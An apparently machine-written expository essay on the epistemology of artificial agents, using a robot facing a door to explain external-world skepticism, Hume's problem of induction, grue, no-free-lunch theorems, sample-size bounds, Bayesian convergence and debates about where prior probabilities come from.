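# Can an artificial agent justify its beliefs about the external world?

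## What does it mean for an artificial agent to justify a belief about the world?

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in data and chooses actions. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that browses the web for someone. To act well, an agent needs beliefs about the *external world*, which here means whatever exists outside the agent and causes its inputs. Those inputs are its only evidence for these beliefs.

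Philosophers have worked on the human version of this problem for centuries. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the modern arguments to René Descartes, who argued in 1641 that people have no certain way to tell that they are not dreaming, and to David Hume, who in 1739 extended doubt to beliefs as ordinary as that the sun will rise tomorrow. The conclusion that worries people most is *external-world skepticism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* entry defines as the view that the only justified attitude to any claim about the world outside one's own mind is to suspend judgment. Hardly any philosophers accept it today, but they study the arguments for it because the premises seem plausible, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to work out which premise is false.

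The same arguments take less imagination to apply to a machine. A robot with one camera is in a corridor, facing a door. The frames that reach its program may come live from the camera, or an engineer may have unplugged the camera and connected software that generates frames of a corridor, perhaps because testing the robot that way is cheap. The robot believes that the door in front of it is open. What would make that belief reasonable?

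### The agent and its record

Computer scientists model the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each time step the agent outputs an action, and the environment receives it, usually changes its internal state, and returns a percept. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this model, writes the history as a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, with a for actions and e for percepts. For the robot, a percept is a camera frame, plus a reward signal if its designers train it by reward. The history generally doesn't include the state of the environment, such as where the door is or which line of the rendering software is running. So the agent's only evidence at any moment is a finite list of its actions and percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that in the general case no simpler summary of the past can replace the full list.

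*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) formally defines an environment as a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. This definition covers both the true environment, which the agent does not know, and the agent's own model of it, which the agent typically learns from data. The definition does not refer to physical objects such as doors or cameras. If a program renders a corridor so well that every possible stream of frames has the same probability as in the real corridor, whatever the robot does, then the real and rendered corridors count as the same environment. Hypotheses that give the same probabilities whatever the agent does are called *observationally equivalent*, and they cause much of the difficulty in this subject.

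### Belief in a modest sense

Saying that a robot has "beliefs" needs some defence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an AI belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the system's internal model, such as an 80 percent probability that a decision will lead to a certain event. They add that the model need not match reality, and they make no claim about what the system's cognition is really like. A degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1 is called a *credence*.

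Credences guide an agent's predictions and actions. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each candidate environment. For each policy, the agent multiplies the total reward the policy would earn in each environment by that environment's probability, then adds up the products. It follows the policy with the largest sum. A robot that gives "open" a credence of 0.9 drives forward, but at 0.4 it may stop and look again.

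Whether language models have beliefs, even in this thin sense, is disputed, but an experiment has made part of the question testable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for sixteen outputs, which were probability estimates, decisions or bets. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's credence, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models it could, and the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse.

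Philosophers who think that having beliefs just is being predictable in this way will consider the matter settled for those models. But Smolin and Wilder themselves grant that a skeptic could accept all their numbers and still not call this "belief". Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny that AI systems hold justified beliefs in the way humans do. The problem of the external world arises either way, because someone who rejects the word "belief" can still ask whether the credences that guide a machine's behavior are well founded.

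### Justification, truth, knowledge and certainty

A *justified* belief is a reasonable or well-founded one, whether or not it is true. If a prankster tapes a life-size photograph of an open doorway over the closed door, the robot's belief is false, but its grounds are as good as they were the day before. A belief can also be true but unjustified, as in the Stanford entry's example of someone who believes that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and happens to be right.

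Edmund Gettier showed in a three-page article in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under *The normative answers*, explains that such cases can be constructed by validly inferring something true from a justified but false belief. Suppose the robot, fooled by the photograph, concludes that at least one door on the corridor is open, and another door, out of its view, really is open. The robot's conclusion is justified, but it is true only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

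Justification comes in degrees, from mere plausibility up to certainty, so an agent that cannot be certain about its surroundings may still have good reason for its beliefs about them. In popular discussions of simulated worlds, people often infer that there is no reason to think the world is real because it could be fake. The serious skeptical arguments do not depend on that inference.

Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. *Internalism* holds that it depends only on what the agent can access from within, such as its record and its reasoning. On this view, two robots with identical programs and histories are equally justified, even if one has a live feed and the other a generated one. *Externalism* holds that outside facts count too, especially the reliability of the agent's methods, which reliabilism makes the test of justification. In that case, the robot with the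 live feed may be justified while the other, with the same frames and credences, is not.

### Bayes' rule at the door

The usual account of how evidence should move credences is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The *prior* is the credence a hypothesis has before the evidence comes into account, and the *posterior* is its credence afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under its rival gives the *likelihood ratio*. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* page puts the relation:

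posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a robot estimating whether a door is open. A certain sensor reading has probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.3 if it is closed, and the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, a credence of about 0.67 that the door is open. A second reading of the same kind, if its errors are independent of the first, doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, the first reading would have raised the robot's credence only to 0.18. In the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics lesson with a similar exercise, the robot reaches a credence of 0.75 that the door is open, then pushes it and looks again, so its next credence depends on both what it did and what it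 saw.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry, the central idea of the Bayesian approach is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

The same rule applies to the question of whether the feed is live or generated. Suppose the robot starts at 99 to 1 in favour of live. If the software imitates the corridor perfectly, each frame is equally probable on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million frames. But suppose the imitation is flawed, and a certain flicker in the shadows appears in one live frame in a thousand and one generated frame in ten. A single flicker then multiplies the odds by 1/100 and brings them to 99 to 100, slightly below even.

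The door calculation also depends on assumptions about the external world. Whoever supplied the figures 0.6 and 0.3 had already assumed that there was a real door and a working sensor pointed at it.

Real machines also fall short of the ideal that Bayes' rule describes. Pollock argued that we cannot assume an autonomous planetary rover has a complete probability distribution, and that it must plan with only "thin" knowledge of probabilities. Bayes' rule still helps show where the skeptical difficulties arise.

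### Three problems

There are three of these difficulties, and people often run them together.

Hume's problem concerns inference from observed to unobserved cases. The robot has found the door open at nine o'clock on two hundred mornings and expects the same tomorrow, but its record doesn't entail this. Philosophers call such an inference *ampliative* because its conclusion goes beyond its premises. The problem is just as serious when the camera is certainly live.

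Descartes's problem concerns the step from inputs to their causes. Suppose the robot has a complete and accurate list of every frame it will ever receive. It no longer faces Hume's problem about future frames, but it still can't tell from the list whether a corridor or a computer causes them. A *skeptical hypothesis* is one on which the agent's inputs are as they are but most of its beliefs about the world are false. A *simulation hypothesis* is one on which a computer program run by someone else produces the agent's surroundings. The generated feed seems to fit both definitions, but they are not equivalent. Descartes imagined an evil demon, with no computer involved, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent inside a thorough simulation would have mostly false beliefs.

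The Stanford entry gives the standard skeptical argument in two premises. Fitted to the robot, it runs:

1. If the robot is justified in believing that it faces an open door, then it is justified in believing that its feed is not a fabrication with no door behind it.
2. The robot is not justified in believing that its feed is not such a fabrication.
3. Therefore the robot is not justified in believing that it faces an open door.

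The first premise rests on a *closure principle*, the idea that justification for a claim carries over to whatever the claim obviously entails. Fred Dretske and others reject this principle, but an exact counterpart holds for credences, because no claim can be more probable than something it entails. A robot with a credence of 0.95 that it faces an open door must give the doorless fabrication a credence of at most 0.05. The argument therefore doesn't depend on certainty.

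The principle that the Open Encyclopedia calls the underdetermination principle supports the second premise. It holds that an agent has reason to believe something only if its reasons favour that belief over the obvious alternatives. If the fabrication is perfect, the frames don't favour the robot's belief over the possibility that they are fabricated, so any reason to prefer one to the other must come from what the robot already believed or assumed.

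That leads to the problem of priors. Two robots can have the same record and the same likelihoods, but one starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its feed is live and the other with odds of 1 to 99. If the fabrication is perfect, they will disagree forever, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If anything determines which starting point is reasonable, it must be something other than the data.

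Priors matter to the other two problems as well, which is one reason for the confusion, but a prior that helps with one may not help with the other. A robot that favours regular patterns will expect the door to be open at nine tomorrow, and that preference may be all it needs to deal with Hume's problem. The preference does little to help it judge whether its feed is real, because a generated corridor can be as regular as a real one. The robot can also use tomorrow's frames to correct a wrong guess about tomorrow, but no frame can correct a wrong guess between observationally equivalent hypotheses.

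### What is special about machines

People share all of this with robots, but an artificial agent's position is unusual in some respects. One is that whoever controls the cable or text buffer that supplies its inputs can replace all of them, and perhaps edit its stored history as well. For humans, such complete replacement is only a philosophers' thought experiment, in which a brain in a vat is wired to a supercomputer that imitates normal perception.

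An engineer can also copy an agent, including its history, and give one copy a live feed and the other a generated one. At the moment of copying, they have the same evidence and the same credences, but if both believe their feed is live, one is wrong. Copies can also come to hold different beliefs without new evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two language models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case was due to which line of reasoning the copy had followed, so there may be no single answer to what the model believes.

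Designers can also judge an artificial agent's beliefs from outside, a view that nobody has of the whole human race. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) took this approach in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that an intelligent program needs a general representation of the world to interpret its inputs, so its designers have to take a position on what knowledge is. They presupposed that the physical world exists and that common sense and science are roughly right about it, rather than starting, as Descartes did, by setting aside everything except "I think, therefore I am". They would test the program's beliefs against what its designers already knew.

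In a later lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy turned this into a thought experiment. Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and patterns in it can act as computers. McCarthy asked whether a program running on such a pattern, with sensors and effectors reaching into the rest of the grid, could work out by experiment that its physics is that of Life. He proposed judging theories of knowledge by whether they would let the program succeed, and later called this kind of study meta-epistemology. *Meta-epistemology in philosophy and artificial intelligence* (1985) defines the field as the relation between the structure of a world and what a knowledge-seeker inside it can know. The thought experiment is a good test for Hume's problem but hardly addresses Descartes's, because a program that correctly worked out the rules of Life could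 still know nothing about the machine running the grid.

*The Epistemological Foundations of Artificial Agents* (2003) starts from the fact that an agent's environment is usually more complex than the agent, which must fit an unbounded world into a bounded representation. The paper relates this task to philosophical problems of skepticism and suggests borrowing philosophers' methods for it. In a companion paper, *The Influence of Epistemology on the Design of Artificial Agents* (2003), the researchers built agents on two sharply contrasting philosophical positions and gave them the same tasks and goals. The agents behaved markedly differently, so the choice of epistemology can matter in practice, but this does not show which position is right.

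Designers who only watch what an agent does may be unable to tell what it believes. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments, then suppose that some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has done and seen. For the new patients, one model gives the first treatment an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.8. The other gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so which treatment is better depends on which model the AI uses. Designers who can inspect the program itself have more evidence than its behaviour alone.

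They also know whether they unplugged the camera. But if they send the robot a message saying its feed is live, that message is another input, and the robot has to decide how far to trust it too.

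## What can a finite amount of data settle?

Suppose for now that the robot's camera is certainly live, which sets Descartes's problem aside. The door has been open at nine o'clock on two hundred mornings. How strongly does this support the robot's expectation that it will be open at nine tomorrow?

### Hume's argument

David Hume argued that no reasoning supports such an expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle. An argument for this principle must be either demonstrative, like a proof in geometry, or based on experience. A demonstrative argument can only establish what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a door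 that is open on two hundred mornings and closed on the next. An argument from experience might be that the robot's expectations about the door have come true every day so far. But this is a reason to trust them tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, so the argument assumes its conclusion.

Hume thought that habit drives these inferences, and that this instinct may be less prone to error than reasoning. He did not want people to stop making them. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant to deny that the inferences are justified or only to explain where they come from.

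Some philosophers accept this circularity. They distinguish an argument that has its conclusion among its premises from one that uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable, and they think the second kind can be harmless. Externalists can explain this by saying that a reliable rule produces justified beliefs whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. A *counterinductive* robot expects the opposite of whatever it has usually seen. Its predictions about the door have nearly all failed, so it infers by its own rule that they will mostly succeed from now on. Defenders of the inductive argument for induction, such as David Papineau, concede that it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already trust induction. They value it as a check that our beliefs are consistent, but that is little help to a designer choosing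 between the two robots.

### Grue

Someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past still has to know in which respects. Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before t, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes from these emeralds using "green" expects the first one examined after t to be green, while someone who uses "grue" expects it to be blue.

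The same argument applies to the door. A record of 200 mornings with the door open at nine fits the rule that it is always open at nine. The record fits equally well the rule that the door is open at nine through morning 200 and closed at nine ever after, or the rule that the change comes after morning 201, and so on. Any finite record fits infinitely many rules, and for every possible future, at least one of those rules predicts it.

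Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a date, and so whether "grue" seems artificial, depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, and would find green artificial. A machine's starting vocabulary consists of the features its designers or its training gave it. A preference for green over grue is part of its *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

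Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, have concluded that there is no single Uniformity Principle and that each inference relies on its own, more specific assumption. The robot's assumption might be that a caretaker unlocks the building at eight. Someone could support that with evidence about caretakers, but the evidence would rely on further assumptions, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Samir Okasha suggests that a regress may be less bad than a circle, since inductive reasoning as a whole no longer depends on one enormous, untestable claim about the world, but a regress still doesn't supply anyone with a first assumption.

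### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results about learning algorithms, known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*, that resemble Hume's argument. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a robot has seen an open door on five mornings, recorded as 11111, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. There are eight possible sequences for the next three mornings. The table gives the number of correct predictions, out of three, for a robot that always predicts "open", one that always predicts "closed", and one that predicts whatever it saw the day before.

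| Next three mornings | Always "open" | Always "closed" | Same as the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

No method, however clever, averages better than 50 percent across all the possible sequences, because whatever a robot predicts at a given point, half of the sequences that are still possible continue with a 1 and half with a 0. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) makes the same count for someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Every method predicts exactly one sequence perfectly and gets exactly one other completely wrong.

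Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms, picks the one that does best on data held back from training. In his view, it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to scientists, arguing that if two of them choose hypotheses by different fixed procedures, there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

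Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this goes too far, because the average gives every sequence the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. A calculation by Laplace shows how much depends on what one treats as equally probable. Suppose that each morning is like a draw from an urn with an unknown proportion of "open" balls, and that every proportion is equally probable at the start. After n open mornings out of N, the probability that the next is open is (n + 1)/(N + 2). For the robot, which has seen 200 open mornings out of 200, that is 201/202, or about 0.995. If every *sequence* of mornings is equally probable instead, the probability stays at 0.5 however many open mornings the robot has seen. Both priors are uniform, and the record gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

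Wolpert argued that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the equal weights, and that he has not done so. A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For any method that turns data alone into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Hilary Putnam proved a version of this for predictors that a computer can run, as Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). So every such method has an inductive bias, and the bias will be wrong for some worlds in which learning is possible.

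Many standard algorithms, however, need a *model* as well as data. The model is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model, in the sense that it will do well if the model is good. They accept that the question of whether the model is good leads back to Hume's problem.

### A guarantee from a finite sample

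Mathematicians can prove a good deal once someone has chosen the hypotheses. Take a finite class H of rules, each of which predicts whether the door is open from such things as the weekday and the sound of footsteps. Let e be the largest acceptable gap between a rule's error rate in the sample and its true error rate. Let d be the acceptable probability that an unlucky sample breaks this limit for at least one rule. Then it is enough to have

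n ≥ ln(2|H|/d) / (2e²)

independent examples, where |H| is the number of rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, to bound the probability that a single rule has a gap larger than e by 2exp(−2ne²). The probability that at least one of |H| rules has such a gap is at most the sum of the individual bounds, 2|H|exp(−2ne²). Requiring this sum to be at most d and solving for n gives the formula.

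With 1,000 rules, and e and d both 0.05, the numerator is ln 40,000, or about 10.6, and n is about 2,120. After that many examples, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every rule's error rate in the sample is within five percentage points of its true rate. In that case, the rule with the fewest errors in the sample has a true error rate at most ten points above that of the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed grows slowly as rules are added, and a million rules would need only about 3,500. Greater precision requires many more examples, since halving e raises the requirement for 1,000 rules to about 8,480. With 1,000 rules, the robot's two hundred mornings can only bring e down to about 0.16.

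Several assumptions carry the guarantee:

- The examples are independent of one another. Successive camera frames, which are nearly identical, are not.
- They all come from one unchanging source, and so do the future cases to which the robot will apply the rule. A robot whose own actions change what it sees next may violate this.
- Someone fixed H without looking at the sample. After looking, one can always construct a rule that fits it perfectly.

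None of these requires H to contain a good rule. If the door opens and closes at random, all thousand rules are wrong about half the time, and the agent will be able to see this from the sample. This is why the guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch results.

Assuming that the source doesn't change also removes the problem of grue, but only by stipulation. "Always open" and "open up to morning 300, then closed" agree about the first 300 mornings, so a sample of the first two hundred can't distinguish them. The robot can project from its sample because its designers have assumed that later mornings are like earlier ones, which is the Uniformity Principle in mathematical form. Under that assumption, though, induction and counterinduction are no longer on a par. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that choosing the rule with the fewest errors in the sample leads towards the best rule in the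 class, while choosing the one with the most errors leads towards the worst.

### Agreement in the long run

Bayesians have a result that does not require independent data. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents with different priors, P and Q, who watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree about its future if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains this condition, called absolute continuity. When it holds, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition also holds the other way round, both agents are certain in advance that they will come to agree.

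If Q stands for the true probabilities instead of a second agent's opinions, the theorem becomes a result about learning. Sterkenburg uses it to show that if an agent spreads its prior over a list of hypotheses, giving each positive weight, and one of them is true, its predictions will converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

The condition is hard to meet. An agent violates it by giving zero probability to what actually happens. An agent with Laplace's prior also violates it if the door opens each morning with a chance of exactly 0.9, because that prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.9. The agent's prediction for each next morning will still approach 0.9, but its opinions about the whole infinite future will never merge with the true probabilities.

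The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement can take. Suppose that two robots consider only two hypotheses, that the door is open every morning or that it is open for the first thousand mornings and closed from then on. One robot gives these credences of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other does the reverse. They meet the theorem's condition because they assign positive probability to the same events. Both hypotheses predict an open door for the first thousand mornings, so neither robot changes its credences during that time. They still disagree as strongly as they did at the start, and they agree completely only when they see whether the door is open the next morning.

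The example works with any number in place of a thousand. So an engineer cannot defend the robot's beliefs on morning 200 by saying that its credences will converge to the truth, because a robot that is badly wrong that morning may also have credences that do.

### Verified, refuted, or decided only in the limit

In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly classified hypotheses by the kind of success a learner can hope for. One closed morning would verify the hypothesis that the door will be closed on at least one morning, but no finite record could refute it. The same observation would refute the hypothesis that the door is open every morning, which no finite record could verify.

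No finite record can verify the hypothesis that the door will be closed on *exactly* one morning, because a second closed morning may always follow. If the door never closes, the hypothesis is false, but no finite record refutes it. A learner can still decide it in the limit. The learner answers "no" until the first closed morning, "yes" after that, and "no" permanently if there is a second. It changes its answer at most twice and always ends with the right one, but it may never know that its current answer is final.

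It is harder still to settle whether the door follows a repeating schedule, perhaps a very long one, because every finite record fits some repeating schedule and also fits sequences that never repeat. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, uses an argument that he traces to Kelly and Clark Glymour to show that every Bayesian agent fails on infinitely many sequences. Suppose the agent never makes up its mind for good. Then whatever it has seen, some continuation will raise its credence in a repeating schedule to at least a half, and after that another will bring it below a half. Alternating between such continuations can keep the agent wavering forever. If the agent does make up its mind for good, it will be wrong on some continuations.

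Non-Bayesian methods have the same difficulty, but Belot objects that Bayesians cannot admit to it. By the standard convergence theorems, an agent must give probability zero to the set of sequences on which it would fail. Yet for agents that never make up their minds for good, that set contains nearly all sequences, in a precise topological sense. He regards this as a kind of arrogance that Bayesian theory requires. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability* (2024), agrees that the agent's certainty is relative to its own prior and that nothing outside it guarantees success. She shows that for several natural classes of problem, success is also typical in Belot's topological sense, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems on which failure is typical.

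In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger replies to Belot that agents learn from finite data and that infinite sequences are an idealisation. Given a reasonably open prior, any finite record is the beginning of some sequences on which the agent would succeed and others on which it would fail, so no observation could distinguish the two kinds of sequence. If a question depends on only finitely many observations, such as whether the door will be open on all of the next thousand mornings, the agent will know the answer once it has made them. In *Bayesian humility* (2016), Elga replies instead that Belot's argument relies on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that they will converge.

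Huttegger's reply covers most of what a working robot needs to know about doors. But he agrees with Belot that people should not overstate the convergence theorems, and he later accepts, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), that a finite investigation may never be able to settle certain hypotheses. An agent's certainty that it will converge also comes from its prior, so that certainty cannot independently support the prior.

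### Hypotheses that no data can separate

The questions so far have been about the data themselves. Descartes's problem is about what causes the data, and there the rival hypotheses may be observationally equivalent. Let A and B be two such hypotheses, and let D be any record. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Because P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every D, the first factor on the right is always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

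In an example from Belot, someone hears the results of a long series of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin favours heads two to one or tails two to one, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Seven heads in ten tosses favour the heads-biased coin by 16 to 1. But a listener who began with a credence of one third in each denomination will have the same credences after a million tosses.

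The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns agreement about future observations, so it cannot resolve a disagreement about whether a robot's feed is live or perfectly generated. From the first day, two robots that disagree only about this make identical predictions about the frames.

A temporary tie can look permanent. "Always open" and "open for only the first thousand mornings" also keep their prior odds for a thousand mornings, but the next morning separates them. The robot can find out which is true by waiting, unless its owners scrap it before then, say on morning 900.

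Sometimes more observation won't help and the robot has to act. Suppose there is a lamp above the door. The door is open half the time, the lamp is lit half the time, and on 95 percent of mornings they match (open and lit, or closed and dark). Perhaps the door works a switch that controls the lamp, or perhaps the lamp's circuit drives a motor that opens the door. Both hypotheses assign a probability of 0.475 to an open door with a lit lamp, and they agree on the other three combinations too, so a robot that only watches will never change its prior odds between them.

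Now suppose the robot pushes the door open itself, on mornings it picks by tossing a coin so that its choice has nothing to do with the lamp. If the door controls the lamp, the lamp will be lit with probability 0.95. If the lamp controls the door, pushing the door makes no difference to the lamp, and the probability is still 0.5. Each time the robot pushes the door and the lamp is lit, the odds that the door controls the lamp go up by a factor of 1.9, and ten such results in a row raise them by a factor of about 613. A single push with the lamp dark favours the other hypothesis by 10 to 1.

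An agent can use an intervention to distinguish between two hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to what it will observe afterward. It therefore can't use one to find out whether its camera frames come from a real corridor or from software that simulates the corridor perfectly, because when it pushes a door, the software generates the frames that a real door would produce.

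## Where can prior probabilities come from?

Suppose a robot gives odds of 99 to 1 that its feed is live rather than perfectly generated. Those odds come from its prior, because no frame can change them. Most proposals about where priors could come from concern ordinary hypotheses, such as those about dice or doors, so each needs a separate test on the question of whether the robot's feed is live.

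### The principle of indifference

Under the oldest proposal, the *principle of indifference*, an agent with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal credence, such as 1/6 for each face of an unfamiliar die.

The best-known objection to the principle of indifference is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. In the version Schwarz discusses in *Simplicity and indifference*, we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres long, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre. Those lengths make up half of the range, so the principle seems to give 1/2. But the cube's volume lies between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a side of at most 1 centimetre means a volume of at most 1, which is an eighth of the range, so the principle also seems to give 1/8. Applied to the area of a face, which lies between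 0 and 4 square centimetres, it seems to give 1/4. A uniform distribution over length is not uniform over the volume V (its density is 1/(6V^(2/3))), so the agent can't be indifferent about both.

The robot's problem is similar. If it lists "live" and "generated" as the two possibilities, each gets 1/2. But an engineer might generate a feed to test the robot, to train it or to amuse visitors. If the robot lists these separately, "live" gets only 1/4.

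Roger White defended the principle of indifference in 2010 by arguing that the judgments of equal support lead to absurdity on their own. Suppose an agent has exactly as much reason to believe that a square's side is at most 1 as that it is longer, and exactly as much reason to believe that its area falls in each of four ranges: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. Then it has as much reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 2 as that the area is at most 1. An area of at most 1 is equivalent to a side of at most 1, and an area above 1 is equivalent to a side longer than 1. The agent has equal reason to believe each of these, so it has as much reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 2 as that it is anywhere above 1, which is absurd. White reached this result without mentioning credences, so he blamed the judgments of equal support rather than the principle.

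Critics reply that an agent can have no more reason for one claim than for another because its reasons are incomparable, and incomparability, unlike equality, isn't transitive. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails. Even if White is right, a robot still has to find out which possibilities its evidence supports equally before it can apply the principle.

Richard Pettigrew defends the principle of indifference by appealing to accuracy. Suppose that a credence c in something true has an inaccuracy of (1 − c)². A robot with a credence of 0.99 in "live" has an inaccuracy of 0.0001 if the feed is live and about 0.98 if it is generated. With a credence of 0.5, its inaccuracy is 0.25 either way, and any other credence would be more inaccurate than that in one of the two cases. An agent that cares most about avoiding the worst case should therefore begin at 0.5. In *Justifying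 the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) offers a related argument based on minimising the worst-case expected loss.

Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected that an agent with Pettigrew's indifferent credences cannot learn from experience. If the robot gives equal credence to every sequence of mornings, as in the no-free-lunch example, it never comes to expect an open door. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer requires such priors, but he thinks rationality has to permit them.

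Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects to treating all possible worlds alike. Someone who sees seventeen green birds on a remote island should expect the next bird to be green, which requires having given regular worlds more credence than irregular ones before seeing any birds. He thinks rational agents should likewise give less weight to skeptical scenarios, even with no evidence against them. The bird example makes a strong case for favouring regularity, but a skeptical scenario such as a generated corridor can be perfectly regular too. The claim about skeptical scenarios therefore needs its own support, and Schwarz treats it as a basic demand of rationality.

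In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2021) thinks that if rationality constrains priors at all, weak principles of indifference are the only serious candidates for the constraint, though he expects them to apply only in some cases. Michael Huemer has used one such principle to argue that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument relies on another, which applies to agents who are unsure which observer they are.

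### Maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes refined the principle of indifference in the 1950s for agents that have some information. The entropy of a list of probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is largest when they are all equal. Jaynes's rule is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what the agent knows, the one with the largest entropy. If the agent knows nothing about a die, each face gets 1/6. If it knows that the average throw is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives probabilities that rise from about 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

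For continuous quantities, the result again depends on the description. Maximising entropy over length gives the short cubes a probability of 1/2, while maximising over volume gives 1/8. Jaynes proposed measuring entropy relative to a background distribution, but the agent then has to choose that distribution, which is a kind of prior.

He also appealed to symmetry. If the choice of units should make no difference, the probability density must be proportional to 1/L, where L is the side length, and calculating by length or by volume then gives the same probability. For sides between 0.01 and 2 centimetres, the probability of a side of at most 1 centimetre is ln 100 / ln 200, or about 0.87. However, the method requires a smallest possible side, because without one the total probability is infinite. Reducing that minimum to 0.0001 centimetres raises the answer to 0.93.

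No transformation like a change of units relates the hypothesis that the frames show a real corridor to the hypothesis that a computer generated them. The frames also don't constrain the odds between a live feed and a perfectly generated one, so maximum entropy assigns "live" a probability of 1/2 on the list of two possibilities and 1/4 on the list of four.

### Coherence and nothing more

Subjective Bayesians, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, require that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability and that the agent update them by Bayes' rule, a policy called *conditionalisation*, but they otherwise leave the choice of prior open. Sterkenburg calls this the Bayesian establishment view and attributes versions of it to Colin Howson and Simon Huttegger. On this view, an agent's prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and the agent's conclusions are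 justified relative to those assumptions.

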